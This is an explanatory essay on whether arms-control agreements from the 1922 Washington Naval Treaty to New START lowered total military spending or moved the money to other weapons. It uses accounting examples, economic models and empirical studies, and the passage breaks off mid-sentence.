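# Do arms-control agreements cut total military spending or only reallocate it?

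## What would it mean for a treaty to cut military spending?

In arms control, states that might fight each other agree to limit their weapons. The best-known results are the naval treaties that the leading sea powers signed in 1922 and 1930, and the nuclear treaties that the United States signed with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from 1972. Larsen and Wirtz (2009), in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, define arms control as any agreement among states to regulate their military capability, including the location, amount, readiness or types of their forces. A narrower definition suits a question about money, in which an arms-control agreement is one between states that limits the number, type, location or testing of weapons.

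An arms-control agreement can change what the armed forces own without changing what they cost. People have long expected these agreements to save money because weapons are expensive, but a government that gives up a battleship can spend the money on cruisers or aircraft instead.

### What agreements limit

The Washington naval treaty of 1922 (*Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, printed in the UK Treaty Series in 1924) combined limits on numbers (measured by total tonnage), quality and location. The United States and the British Empire could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the largest gun-armed warships), Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to build new bases or fortifications on a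 list of their Pacific territories. Nuclear weapons led to limits on testing. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but kept the right to test underground.

A treaty's effect on the budget depends on what it limits. A cap on total tonnage removes whole ships from a navy's building plans, while a cap on quality makes each ship cheaper than it might have been but doesn't limit how many the navy may buy. The Washington Naval Treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no ceiling on total cruiser tonnage, so each navy could build as many 10,000-ton cruisers as its legislature would pay for.

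### Saving money as an aim

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave arms control three aims in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the starting point for most later writing on the subject. As quoted by Larsen and Wirtz, these were to prevent a war that neither side wants, to make the arms competition cheaper and less dangerous, and to limit the destruction if war breaks out anyway. Hedley Bull, another founder of the field, also hoped arms control would free economic resources that states were squandering on armaments. Governments had voiced this hope much earlier. The Washington signatories wrote in their preamble that they wished to "reduce the burdens of competition in armament", and the powers that met in London in 1930 used nearly the same words in the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps.

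Larsen and Wirtz reason that a treaty can cut spending if it gives states the same security with fewer weapons. If it outlaws a technology, states also avoid paying to research, produce, deploy and maintain it. But a government that feels less safe under the treaty, or sees a new opportunity in the weapons that remain legal, has a motive to put the savings back into its military. Economists use models of substitution between weapons to predict when this will happen.

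Strategists disagreed about how much saving money mattered as an aim of arms control. Michael Krepon, writing for the Stimson Center, recalls that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn counted lower defence costs among the objectives but ranked them below the others. In 1976 Bernard Brodie, another nuclear strategist, wrote that saving money was the stated aim he sympathised with most, because he thought war between the superpowers was already so unlikely that arms control could do little about it. In his view, the 1972 treaty on missile defence had spared taxpayers an expensive system that did not work well. Most of the field disagreed with him. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, bases his whole analysis on the assumption that the main objective is to make war less likely, and Larsen and Wirtz find that in practice the effort to prevent a surprise nuclear attack overshadowed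 concern about cost.

In *The Future of Arms Control*, Schelling thought it unclear whether arms control would necessarily reduce the level of armament. Larsen and Wirtz add that states might even agree to increase some categories of weapons if the increase made a crisis less dangerous. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how a state can also seek an advantage through limits that bind its rival more tightly than itself. Governments have usually pursued several of these purposes in the same negotiation. So a treaty that saved no money may still have done what its signatories mainly wanted, and a preamble about the burden of armaments is poor evidence that anyone intended to cut military spending.

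### Which spending, and compared with what

People who argue over whether a treaty saved money are often talking about different kinds of spending. One is spending on the limited category, the class of weapon that the agreement caps or bans. Another is spending on substitutes, the weapons that the agreement does not limit and that can do some of the same military work. Whether the treaty cut military spending depends on total military spending, which is everything a state spends on its armed forces in a year. This includes spending outside the defence ministry's budget, such as the US Department of Energy's spending on building nuclear warheads.

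The first US–Soviet nuclear agreement, in 1972, shows how far these sums can diverge. It limited the launchers of long-range missiles but not the number of warheads. *Arms control, total warhead numbers, defence expenditure*, from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), reports that both sides made up for the limit on missile numbers by mounting several warheads on each missile. Spending on launchers alone would therefore leave out the effort that went into warheads, and spending on warheads alone would not show whether the total rose or fell.

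Each sum also needs to be compared with what the state would have spent without the treaty, rather than with what it spent the year before. Suppose a state spends 100 this year and would have spent 120 next year because of a rival's building programme. If it signs a treaty and spends 110, the treaty has saved it 10, even though its spending has risen by 10. Now suppose a war has just ended and spending would have fallen from 100 to 70 without a treaty. If the state signs one and spends 68, the treaty has saved it only 2, although its spending has fallen by 32.

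Spending under a treaty should be compared with a baseline, which is an estimate of what the state would have spent without the agreement, because budgets can also fall for other reasons. Military budgets and nuclear arsenals both fell sharply in the 1990s, and EPRS attributes part of the fall to easing tension and Russia's economic crisis. Money that becomes available for other uses because a threat has receded is called a peace dividend, and a state can have one without signing an agreement.

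Analysts cannot observe what a government would have spent without a treaty, so they estimate this baseline, often from the plans the government held before it signed. Such plans tend to overstate the savings. In 1922 the Washington signatories agreed to abandon their capital-ship building programmes, but counting the full price of those programmes as money saved could overstate the treaty's effect. The US Congress had already disapproved of the naval expansion that President Wilson's administration proposed in 1919, and some of those ships might never have been launched. The baseline also depends on the rival's behaviour, because without a treaty each side would have been reacting to the other. Even with a good baseline, proving that the treaty caused the difference in spending is a separate and harder task.

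Whether a treaty appears to cut spending can also depend on the period measured. The Washington treaty barred most new capital ships for ten years from November 1921, and the London treaty of 1930 extended the pause to the end of 1936, with exceptions for France and Italy. But the London signatories also agreed that a state could delay replacing an old ship without losing the right to replace it. A battleship built in 1937 instead of 1931 therefore counts as a saving if the tally stops in 1936, but only as a postponement if it runs to 1940.

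### Real spending and share of GDP

Comparing military spending across several years requires adjusting for inflation, and the adjusted figure is called real spending. At 3 per cent annual inflation, prices rise by about a third in ten years, so a budget that grew by a fifth in cash over that time shrank in real terms.

Many writers instead give military spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The two measures can move in opposite directions. A state with a GDP of 1,000 and military spending of 50, both in constant prices, spends 5 per cent of GDP on its armed forces. If GDP grows to 1,500 and military spending to 60, spending rises by a fifth but its share of GDP falls to 4 per cent. If GDP instead shrinks to 600 and military spending to 42, spending falls by 16 per cent but its share rises to 7 per cent.

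Military spending as a share of GDP measures how heavily the armed forces weigh on a society. EPRS uses it that way when it puts US spending in the 1980s at over 6 per cent of GDP and Soviet spending at an "economically ruinous" 15 per cent. Real spending is a better measure of whether a treaty led to cuts, because the share can fall simply because the economy grew faster than spending.

### The accounting

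The gross saving is the amount by which spending on the category the treaty limits falls below the baseline. The offset rate is the share of that saving which the state spends on other military purposes, whether close substitutes or soldiers' pay. At a rate of 0 the state keeps the whole saving, at 1 it reallocates all of it, and above 1 it spends more on other military purposes than the treaty saved. The verification cost is what the state pays for the inspections, monitoring and destruction of equipment that the treaty requires.

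Spending on the limited category falls by the gross saving. Other military spending rises by the gross saving times the offset rate. Adding the two, and then the verification cost, gives:

change in total = −(gross saving) × (1 − offset rate) + verification cost

A negative result is a cut. With a gross saving of 30 and a verification cost of 1, the outcomes are as follows.

| Offset rate | Limited category | Other military spending | Verification cost | Change in total |
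|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | 0 | +1 | −29 |
| 0.5 | −30 | +15 | +1 | −14 |
| 1 | −30 | +30 | +1 | +1 |
| 1.2 | −30 | +36 | +1 | +7 |

Total spending stops falling when the offset rate reaches 1 minus the ratio of verification cost to gross saving, which here is 29/30, or about 0.97. For a smaller treaty, with a gross saving of 3 and the same verification cost of 1, the break-even rate would be about 0.67.

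Verification under the Washington treaty did not require inspectors. Governments notified one another of the keel dates and displacement of their new capital ships and carriers. Their larger obligation was to disable the ships they were giving up immediately, which they had to do within six months, and to sink them, break them up or convert them into targets within eighteen months. The later nuclear treaties added inspectors on the other side's territory.

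The offset rate can also be negative. If an agreement calms a rivalry enough for states to trim forces it doesn't cover, other military spending falls too. At an offset rate of −0.2, the change in the example is −35. EPRS suggests something similar about the two START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, which arguably let Russia and the United States make deeper reductions than they otherwise would have by assuring each side that the other was reducing too.

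Errors in the baseline carry over into any estimate of the offset rate. Suppose other military spending rose by 15 because of a treaty, and an analyst who uses the old building plans as the baseline estimates the gross saving at 30. The estimated offset rate is then 0.5 and the total appears to fall by 14. If legislators would have cancelled a third of those plans anyway, the true gross saving is 20, the offset rate is 0.75 and the total falls by only 4. Other spending counts towards the offset rate only where it exceeds what the state would have spent without the treaty, because budgets can also rise for unrelated reasons, such as a war elsewhere.

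### The agreements

The table lists, by year of signature, the main agreements whose effects on spending are disputed. "Strategic" weapons are those with the range to strike the other superpower's homeland.

| Agreement | Parties | What it limited | What it left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | United States, British Empire, Japan, France, Italy | Total tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers; size and guns of individual ships; new Pacific bases | Total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines; aircraft; armies |
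| London Naval Treaty, 1930 | The same five, with the main new caps for the first three | New capital ships until the end of 1936; cruiser, destroyer and submarine tonnage | Warships of 600 tons or less; French and Italian totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines; aircraft; armies |
| SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) interim agreement, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Launchers for strategic missiles on land and in submarines | Warheads per missile; bombers |
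| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Defences against strategic missiles: two sites each, with 100 interceptors per site | Offensive weapons; defences against aircraft |
| SALT II, 1979 (never ratified) | United States, Soviet Union | Strategic missile launchers and heavy bombers; warheads on each type of missile | Total number of warheads; most shorter-range nuclear weapons |
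| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | United States, Soviet Union | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft; other countries' missiles |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), 1990 | Members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact | Tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals | Navies; nuclear weapons; equipment outside that area |
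| START I (Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty), 1991 | United States, Soviet Union | Deployed strategic missiles and bombers (1,600 each side) and the warheads attributed to them (6,000) | Shorter-range nuclear weapons; warheads in storage |
| New START, 2010 | United States, Russia | Deployed strategic warheads (1,550 each side) and deployed missiles and bombers (700) | Shorter-range nuclear weapons; warheads in storage; missile defences |

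A treaty cap does not guarantee a gross saving. If the cap is above what a state would have built anyway, the treaty saves nothing in that category. A state can also treat the cap as a building target. The London treaty allowed the United States eighteen heavy cruisers, and its Article 18 recorded the American intention to complete fifteen of them by 1935. Article 21 also allowed the caps to be raised. If new construction by a power not bound by them threatened the security of the United States, Britain or Japan, the threatened state could increase its tonnage after notifying the other two, which could then increase theirs in proportion.

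## Why might the money move to another weapon?

A treaty can stop states from competing in one kind of weapon, but their reasons for competing remain, so they look for another kind and may move money to it. *Economics of the Arms Race* (1983), by the economist Christopher Green, compares partial arms agreements to US airline regulation. The government controlled fares until 1978, so airlines competed on other things. How much money moves depends on the price of the substitutes, how the treaty affects the rival, and who controls the money the treaty frees.

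### Replacing the lost capability

Governments buy weapons to do particular jobs, such as sinking an enemy's fleet or destroying its missiles. If a treaty takes away the weapon used for one of these jobs, the government looks for the next best one, as navies turned from battleships to cruisers in the 1920s. The substitute will usually cost more for the same result, since otherwise the government would already have chosen it.

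In a simple model, made up for illustration, a state must counter a threat T. The banned weapon costs 1 per unit of threat countered, and the next best weapon costs c, which is more than 1. Before the treaty, the state spends T. The treaty also binds the rival, whose compliance reduces the threat to T′. The state then spends c × T′, so its total spending falls only if T′/T is below 1/c.

With T = 100 and c = 1.5, the treaty lowers total spending only if the threat shrinks by more than a third. If T′ is 80, the state spends 120, up from 100 before the treaty. If T′ is 50, it spends 75. In both cases, spending on the banned weapon falls from 100 to zero, so the gross saving is 100. The offset rate is therefore 1.2 when T′ is 80 and 0.75 when T′ is 50.

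Most treaties cap a weapon rather than ban it. Suppose a cap lets the state keep enough of the cheap weapon to counter 40 units of threat, and the state must counter the rest with the more expensive one.

| Threat left after the rival complies (T′) | Total under a ban | Total under a cap of 40 units |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 130 |
| 80 | 120 | 100 |
| 50 | 75 | 55 |
| 30 | 45 | 30 |

In the top row, the treaty leaves the threat unchanged and the state pays more for the same security. In general, if a state was already countering a threat as cheaply as it could, losing one of its options cannot save it money unless the threat shrinks or the state accepts less security. A state that was wasting money might save some if the treaty happened to remove a weapon it did not need.

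Economists usually treat an arms limit as a ration, like a wartime ration of petrol that makes a household travel by train. Okamura (1996), in *The Welfare Effects of Disarmament on the United States*, estimated American costs with and without such a ration to measure the gain from a disarmament treaty between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The study measured the gain in welfare, which is broader than money, so a treaty could raise welfare without cutting the military budget.

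The simple model also assumes that the state wants the same protection at any price. Rothenberg (1967), in *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems*, noted that security competes with other national goals, so a state may seek less of it when the cost rises. If a cost of 1.5 led the state to counter only 65 of the 80 remaining units, it would spend about 98, a small saving, whereas the simple model gave an overspend of 20. If each 1 per cent rise in cost led the state to buy 1 per cent less, spending would depend only on the threat, not on the price of the substitute. Rothenberg thought the effect too small to matter in his own case, in which one superpower's missile defences made the other's attack more expensive.

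He also observed that weapons in the same force can complement as well as replace each other. A navy that gives up aircraft carriers needs fewer escort ships. When weapons are complements, a limit on one also reduces spending on the other, so the offset rate is negative.

We can test the replacement argument against budget data. If it is right, the extra money should go to weapons that do the same job as the limited one, and the shift should come after the limit starts to bind. If a navy loses its battleships and the money goes to army pay, replacement cannot explain the move. It also cannot explain the growth of a cruiser programme that was growing just as fast before the treaty.

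### Relief from the rival's limits

T′ is smaller than T because the treaty limits the rival too. Green illustrates why this matters with two states that have similar arms and distrust each other. Each starts with a security score of 1.0. If both raise military spending, both drop to 0.8, because the world is more heavily armed and neither has gained on the other. If only one does so, it rises to 1.2 and its rival falls to 0.7. Each state scores higher by spending more, whatever its rival does, so both spend more and end up at 0.8 instead of 1.0. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A treaty that both sides trust lets them stay at 1.0 for less money.

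How much less depends on how strongly each state reacts to the other. The British mathematician Lewis Richardson proposed that a state's arms grow in response to its rival's arms and its own grievances, and shrink under the weight of its own arms, because they are tiring and expensive to keep up. With invented numbers, his equation for one state might be:

yearly change in own arms = 10 + 0.4 × (rival's arms) − 0.5 × (own arms)

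If the rival has 100 units, the state settles at 100, where the yearly change is zero. If a treaty holds the rival to 50, the state settles at 60, even if the treaty doesn't limit the state itself.

A formula in Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), gives a less encouraging answer. They write the value a state gets from its military effort as:

(1 − m) + g × m/(m + r)

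Here m is the share of its resources that the state spends on its military and r is the rival's share. The first part is what the state has left for other uses, and the second is its share of whatever the two are competing over. A hawkish state, one that values this prize highly, has a high g. The most valuable m is √(g × r) − r. If g is 0.4 and the rival cuts its military share from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, the state's best share falls from 8.6 to 6.9 per cent, a cut of only a fifth in response to the rival's cut of a half. If g is 0.1, the state's best share rises slightly, from 2.3 to 2.5 per cent, because the rival had been outspending it heavily and the treaty has made it worth competing again.

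Kreps and colleagues also cite work by the political scientist James Fearon on how far states can safely cut. Either side might break the agreement and use its military advantage to extract concessions or start a war, so neither will cut below a certain level.

Economists have tested Richardson's theory on the US–Soviet arms race, but Green's review of the results gives little hope of a reliable figure for relief. McGuire (1977) found modest support for the theory and concluded that the race would level off, though with much larger forces than either side had in the mid-1970s. Desai and Blake then fitted a different equation to his data and found that only the growth rate of armaments would level off. Gillespie and colleagues found no levelling off between the two superpowers alone, but did find it between NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

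The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, disputes the claim that other nuclear powers will show restraint if the United States does. In a separate publication, it says that Russia did not match American restraint on nuclear testing, but restraint by one side is a poor guide to a treaty that binds both. The institute also cites the Soviet general Nikolai Detinov, who took part in Soviet arms control, as saying that the 1972 ABM Treaty freed resources for new missiles with multiple warheads. This directly concerns a shift of resources between weapons, but it is one participant's account, relayed by a critic of the treaty, and it gives no spending figures.

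If relief is real, a state's spending in areas the treaty does not cover should fall after its rival has complied. A fall that began before the rival had dismantled anything would need another explanation. One may be that, as Kreps and colleagues point out, some leaders want to cut military spending whatever the rival does and welcome a treaty as political cover. Spending would then fall after signature even without relief.

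### How broad the limit is

The price of a substitute weapon depends on how much the treaty covers. In *Mechanics of some limited disarmament measures*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Ferguson (1961) analysed how disarmament measures affect the economics of military power. He found that agreements have a greater effect the more broadly they define the weapons they limit. He also identified conditions in which a narrow agreement does more good than it appears to.

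To help explain his findings, suppose three weapons can do the same job, at costs of 1, 1.5 and 2.5 per unit of threat countered.

| What the treaty bans | Cheapest legal weapon | Rise in the cost of the job |
|---|---|---|
| The cheapest weapon | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| The middle weapon | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Banning both weapons raises the cost by more than the two separate bans combined. Ferguson found that narrow measures can reinforce one another in this way, under the restricted conditions he assumed. He also noted that banning an inefficient weapon that nobody uses may still be useful. In the table, a ban on the middle weapon has no effect until a later treaty bans the cheapest one.

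A narrow agreement is worth more if it makes the next one easier. Suppose a ban on the cheapest weapon raises the cost by 0.5, and a later ban on the middle one would raise it by a further 1. If the later ban has a 10 per cent chance of happening, the expected total rise is 0.6. If signing the narrow agreement lifts that chance to 40 per cent, the expected rise becomes 0.9.

Ferguson's last argument is that several narrow agreements together may make a secret force disproportionately difficult to build. If a cheating country has a 50 per cent chance of hiding each of three banned activities, and the chances are independent, it has only a one in eight chance of hiding all three.

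These effects on military power do not carry over directly to budgets. A broad ban makes military power more expensive, and a state determined to counter the threat anyway will pay the higher price. With T′ = 50, the state in the earlier model spends 75 if only the cheapest weapon is illegal and 125 if the two cheapest are. The broad ban saves money compared with the narrow one only if it also removes more of the rival's forces. If it reduces T′ to 30, the state spends 75, the same as under the narrow ban, but faces a smaller threat. A treaty that covered every weapon able to counter the threat would end spending on countering it, because the state would have no legal weapon to buy for that purpose.

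Ferguson's case for starting with narrow agreements would fail if they usually made governments less willing to pursue wider ones, for example because governments believed they had dealt with the problem. The naval powers did move from a narrow treaty in 1922 to a broader one in 1930, but that sequence alone does not show that the first treaty made the second easier.

### Fixed budget ceilings

The argument so far treats the state as a single buyer that works out what it needs and pays for it. In practice, the government often sets a total first, based on what it thinks the country can afford, and the armed services then compete for shares of it. Suppose the total is 300 and the navy had meant to spend 30 of it on battleships. If a treaty cancels the battleships but the total stays at 300, the services spend the 30 on other things. The offset rate is then exactly 1, even if the new purchases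 do nothing that a battleship did.

A defence ministry can readily find another use for money that a treaty frees, such as covering the rising cost of equipment. Green cites an estimate by Gansler, who studied the defence industry, that the real cost of American military equipment was rising by 5 per cent a year. At that rate, a ministry that spends 100 on equipment needs 105 the next year to buy the same things. If a treaty frees 5, officials can spend it all on the higher cost and truthfully report that they have no savings to return.

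A ceiling can keep the freed money inside the military budget, but it cannot explain a rise in the total after a treaty, since that requires a higher ceiling. The argument also fails if the finance ministry takes the freed money back. It is most convincing over a year or two, because governments regularly set new totals and can take a treaty into account when they do.

Rothenberg compared two kinds of treaty that limit forces rather than budgets. If a treaty limits only offensive weapons, each side has a reason to build up its defences, because the other can no longer cancel them out by adding missiles. This build-up is held back only by the country's other uses for the money and by the fear that the rival will see it as preparation for an attack and abandon the treaty. If the treaty instead sets one limit for all forces and lets each side choose its own mix, each side must give up offensive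 weapons to add defensive ones. Rothenberg expected neither superpower to give up much offence for defence under such a treaty, given the technology of the 1960s. An overall limit therefore gives states much less room to add to their spending than a limit on offence alone.

The politics of approving a treaty can increase defence effort in areas that the treaty leaves free. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and most senators know much less than the president about whether the rival can be trusted. Kreps and colleagues argue that a dovish president has a credibility problem, since a dove might sign even if the rival were likely to cheat. Such a president can win over a few hawkish senators who specialise in defence, whose approval reassures the others, by promising them a "ratification premium", usually more defence effort in those areas. The specialists'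 approval still reassures other senators when everyone knows about the bargain, provided the specialists are hawkish enough.

One paper compares two pairs of treaties, signed by Nixon and Carter in the 1970s and by George W. Bush and Obama after 2000. It concludes that in each pair the Democrat had to offer substantial concessions while the Republican had no trouble, and infers that the total cut in American military effort may be smaller than a treaty's headline numbers imply. Two pairs are a small sample, and a hawkish president who had to concede as much as a dove for the same kind of treaty would count against the theory.

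### From buying known weapons to developing new ones

A cap on numbers leaves states free to improve the weapons they keep and to invent others. After the SALT I agreement had set rough ceilings on numbers, Gelber observed in *Technical Innovation and Arms Control* that each side was under pressure to create better weapons. He considered the wording of limits on quality one of the main difficulties in extending the agreement.

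In 1981, the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator built a formal model of this shift, which Green draws on. They argued, contrary to the usual expectation, that treaties like SALT would generally speed up the qualitative arms race, in which states compete to have better weapons rather than more of them. This could raise spending and leave both sides less secure.

In the model, defence bureaus, the parts of a government that run military programmes, make the decisions. A bureau can spend its money on existing weapons or on research and development (R&D) for new ones. A treaty that limits existing weapons restricts the first use but not the second. The model's two theorems identify the conditions under which a treaty leads to new weapons technology and to higher military spending. A treaty in this model can therefore raise spending, but not every treaty does.

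A numerical example, simpler than their model, helps separate the assumptions behind the two results. A bureau with a budget of 100 a year spends 80 on missiles and 20 on R&D. A treaty caps its missile purchases at 50, which frees 30.

- If the legislature takes the 30 back, the total falls to 70 and R&D stays at 20.
- If the bureau keeps the 30, R&D rises to 50 and the total stays at 100.
- If the R&D then produces a new missile that the treaty does not cover, and the legislature pays 40 a year for it on top of everything else, the total rises to 140.

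Faster innovation needs only two assumptions, that the bureau keeps some of the freed money and that R&D remains legal. Higher spending also requires the legislature to pay extra for what the R&D produces, and this third assumption is the hardest to justify. The legislature might agree because it fears the rival is developing the same thing, or because the bureau knows more about the new weapon and can make refusal look dangerous. In 1981, economists had no satisfactory theory of how a president, a legislature and a military bureaucracy settle a budget between them. Brito and Intriligator continued to start from the behaviour of those who acquire weapons, and extended that approach into a general theory of arms races in *Arms races and proliferation* (1995).

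Development costs also make the gross saving proportionally smaller than the cut in numbers. Green points out that development is a large fixed cost, so each weapon gets cheaper as the production run gets longer. A treaty that shortens the run makes each weapon more expensive. If a missile costs 1,000 to develop and 10 to build, a hundred of them cost 2,000 and fifty cost 1,500, so halving the number saves only a quarter. If the state has already paid for development, the treaty still saves 500, but the state can't recover the 1,000. If it then designs a replacement, it must pay for development again before it has a single new weapon.

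Strategy, rather than bureaus, may be the main cause of the shift. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), recent scholars have argued that Washington used the SALT negotiations to limit Soviet advantages, including numbers, while leaving its own lead in high technology unrestricted. If so, American leaders wanted competition to move to quality, and spending shifted because of that strategy. Green treats the two explanations as compatible, with strategy accounting better for high-level decisions and bureaucratic habit for the daily choices that keep an arms race going. If bureaus drive the shift, however, R&D should rise most in the programmes that lost purchases to the treaty, whether or not the new technology favours that country. If strategy drives it, the increase should be concentrated where the country already leads, and plans for it should exist before the treaty is signed.

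Budget data could refute the innovation result fairly directly, by showing that R&D stayed flat after a treaty or grew no faster in the programmes the treaty limits than in those it leaves alone. The spending result is harder to refute because, if total spending fell after a treaty, Brito and Intriligator could reply that their conditions for a rise did not hold. A fair test would first have to establish whether the legislature was willing to pay for new weapons.

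In *Arms Races*, Huntington thought that a qualitative race might be a "most desirable form of competition" between the superpowers, compared with the limited wars they might otherwise fight.

A treaty could also try to stop money from moving into R&D. Dudzinsky and Digby (1976), in *Qualitative Constraints on Conventional Armaments*, describe the strictest version as a ban on developing, testing, producing and deploying any weapon in an agreed category of performance. A treaty that bans only deployment lets a state keep paying for development, testing and even production. Dudzinsky and Digby thought the United States might find a combination of limits on quality and numbers more acceptable than the strictest ban.

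## What do studies across many treaties find?

Any one treaty coincides with other events that can also change a military budget, such as a war, a recession or a change of government. Averaging over many treaties makes any one such event less likely to decide the result. The political scientist Vally Koubi did this for nearly two centuries of agreements.

### Two centuries of agreements

Koubi (1994), in *Military Buildups and Arms-Control Agreements*, used data from 1816 to 1992 to examine military spending before and after agreements that restricted the level of arms, and how often states came into conflict afterwards. The agreements tended to come while a military buildup was slowing down. Spending was lower after them only in the short run, but international conflict became significantly less frequent.

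If military spending grows by 10 per cent one year, 6 per cent the next and 3 per cent the year after, each budget is larger than the last, but a treaty signed in the third year comes after growth has already begun to slow.

*Arms control agreements*, Koubi's thesis at the University of Rochester, covers 1816 to 1987 and puts the short run at three years, after which states went back to building up. It also compares "peace" treaties, which control the level or quality of armaments, with "war" treaties, which lay down humanitarian rules for fighting. Military spending was lower at the time of peace treaties than at the time of war treaties. It tended to fall shortly before a peace treaty and rise shortly before a war treaty.

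The war treaties are a useful comparison because humanitarian rules give a state little reason to buy fewer guns, yet Koubi found about three years of restraint after them too. If a similar lull follows treaties that limit no weapons, the limits cannot fully explain the lull after a peace treaty. Both types need rivals who are willing to negotiate, and that willingness may hold budgets down for a while. Spending had also been rising before the war treaties, so it may just be coming down from a peak afterward. The lull after peace treaties could still be deeper, in which case the limits would explain part of it.

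Three years of restraint may save money or only delay spending, as when the London treaty postponed battleships. Suppose a state would have spent 100 a year without a treaty and spends 95 a year for three years with one. If it then returns to 100, it has saved 15 for good. If it spends 105 a year for the next three years to catch up, it has saved nothing. A return to military buildups is consistent with either outcome.

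Smaller budgets probably do not explain why conflict became less frequent. *Military Spending and War*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, uses 75 years of data from many countries. It reports that increases in military spending do not affect the risk of conflict in the short run and slightly reduce conflict in the long run. Lower tension between rivals could explain both the treaty and the decline in conflict. Koubi's thesis finds that peace treaties both follow and precede periods of low tension.

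### Who signs, and when

Some of the factors that lead states to sign a treaty also determine their budgets, which creates a selection problem. Suppose ten pairs of rivals are all raising military spending by 5 per cent a year. Relations improve in four of the pairs, which each sign a treaty and slow their increases to 1 per cent, but would have done so without one. An analyst who compares them with the other six pairs finds a gap of 4 percentage points, none of which the treaties caused.

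The problem is worse because so few states sign arms-control agreements. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) start from the puzzle that rivals could negotiate to save resources they spend on arms, but rarely do. If most rivals pass up that saving, the few that reach agreements probably differ from the rest.

The United States was already cutting its real defence purchases when it signed the first SALT agreements in 1972. In national polls, the share of Americans who wanted more defence spending minus the share who wanted less fell by 38 points in 1968, to −33, and reached −39 in 1970. Real defence purchases then fell every year from 1969 to 1976. Starting a comparison in 1972 would make SALT appear to have caused a decline that began three years earlier.

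Researchers who matched these polls to US budgets could account for about 65 per cent of the variation in yearly spending growth from 1966 to 1989. Their equation used only the previous year's opinion, with a control for people who wanted no change or had no view, and did not include treaties. They also warned that defence officials had helped to shape public opinion, so the shift in the polls may have begun inside the government. Either way, it came before the treaty.

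A new threat could also explain the later return to higher spending. Ostrom and Marra (1986), in *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate*, found that the United States reacted to its estimates of Soviet military spending, and they attributed a very substantial part of the American increases after 1978 directly to this reaction. A tally like Koubi's would count those years as a lull after SALT followed by a reversal. A critic of SALT could reply that the agreements helped create the threat by freeing Soviet resources for other weapons, as General Detinov's account of the ABM Treaty suggests.

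Selection can also hide a saving. Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, studied races to develop a new weapon and found that states devote more resources to development when they are technologically level, and that both sides try harder when the one behind catches up. She also concluded that treaties restricting research and development are possible only early in a race, before a major breakthrough.

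Such a treaty would arrive before the race became expensive. Suppose each side spends 5 a year on research when it signs, and would have spent 40 a year once the race was close. If the treaty holds spending at 5, it saves each side 35 a year, but the budget looks the same before and after. Comparing spending before and after signature can therefore overstate or understate a treaty's effect on spending.

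### The superpower budgets year by year

Another approach is to study one rivalry closely. If researchers could explain how American and Soviet military budgets normally affected each other, they could look for a change when a treaty took effect. But they have struggled to explain that normal pattern.

*A Cybernetic Model of the U.S. Defense Expenditure Policy-Making Process* (Marra, 1984) reviewed the existing studies and described a growing consensus that the United States did not react to Soviet military spending. Cusack and Ward had found no link between yearly changes in the two budgets. Majeski, who used total spending, attributed the momentum of the American budget to domestic causes. Marra thought these results odd because American officials regularly justified their budget requests by pointing to the Soviet Union. In January 1981, for example, Defence Secretary Harold Brown called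 the Soviet challenge the most significant threat the country faced.

Marra suspected that the earlier models had misdescribed the budget process. In Marra's model, the armed services make a request, the president recommends a budget, Congress appropriates money and the Department of Defense spends it. At each step, the decision-makers attend to a few factors in order of importance. Marra estimated the model by trying to explain with each factor what the previous ones had not. For the fiscal years 1947 to 1980, Marra found that decision-makers responded to Soviet behaviour as well as to domestic politics and the economy.

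The disagreement continued after this model. In 1998, Kinsella and Chung's *The Long and the Short of an Arms Race* still described careful researchers who found no correlation between the American and Soviet military budgets over forty years. If those researchers were right, limits on Soviet forces would not have lowered the American budget, and a treaty could have lowered it only by removing American weapons or changing opinion at home.

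Poor data may account for some of the confusion. Walsh, writing on the American debate of the 1970s, says Soviet military spending was hard to measure because analysts had to work out what a rouble was worth in dollars, Soviet military work was spread across several ministries, and the state kept much of it secret. American officials could react only to an estimate, so a revised estimate might change the US budget even if Soviet spending stayed the same.

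Models of this kind also have a circularity problem. If each country's budget depends on the other's, an equation that explains only the American budget may mistake American influence on Moscow for Soviet influence on Washington. Shishko (1977), in *Defense budget interactions revisited*, tried to correct for this in an existing model of American, Soviet and Chinese budgets, using new CIA estimates of Soviet spending. Neither the corrected nor the uncorrected version gave results that could help the United States choose a strategy. He recommended modelling specific areas of military competition instead, and allowing for different delays in each side's response and for mistaken beliefs such as the American belief in a "missile gap".

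McGinnis and Williams (1989), in *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry*, treated the United States and the Soviet Union as one system. They modeled military spending and diplomatic hostility using vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from the past values of all of them. They argued that people in each government act on the threats and costs they expect in the future. If so, officials may adjust a budget while a treaty is still being negotiated, and a study that looks for a change when the treaty is signed would miss it.

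A direct test for a break at SALT would add a treaty term to an equation such as:

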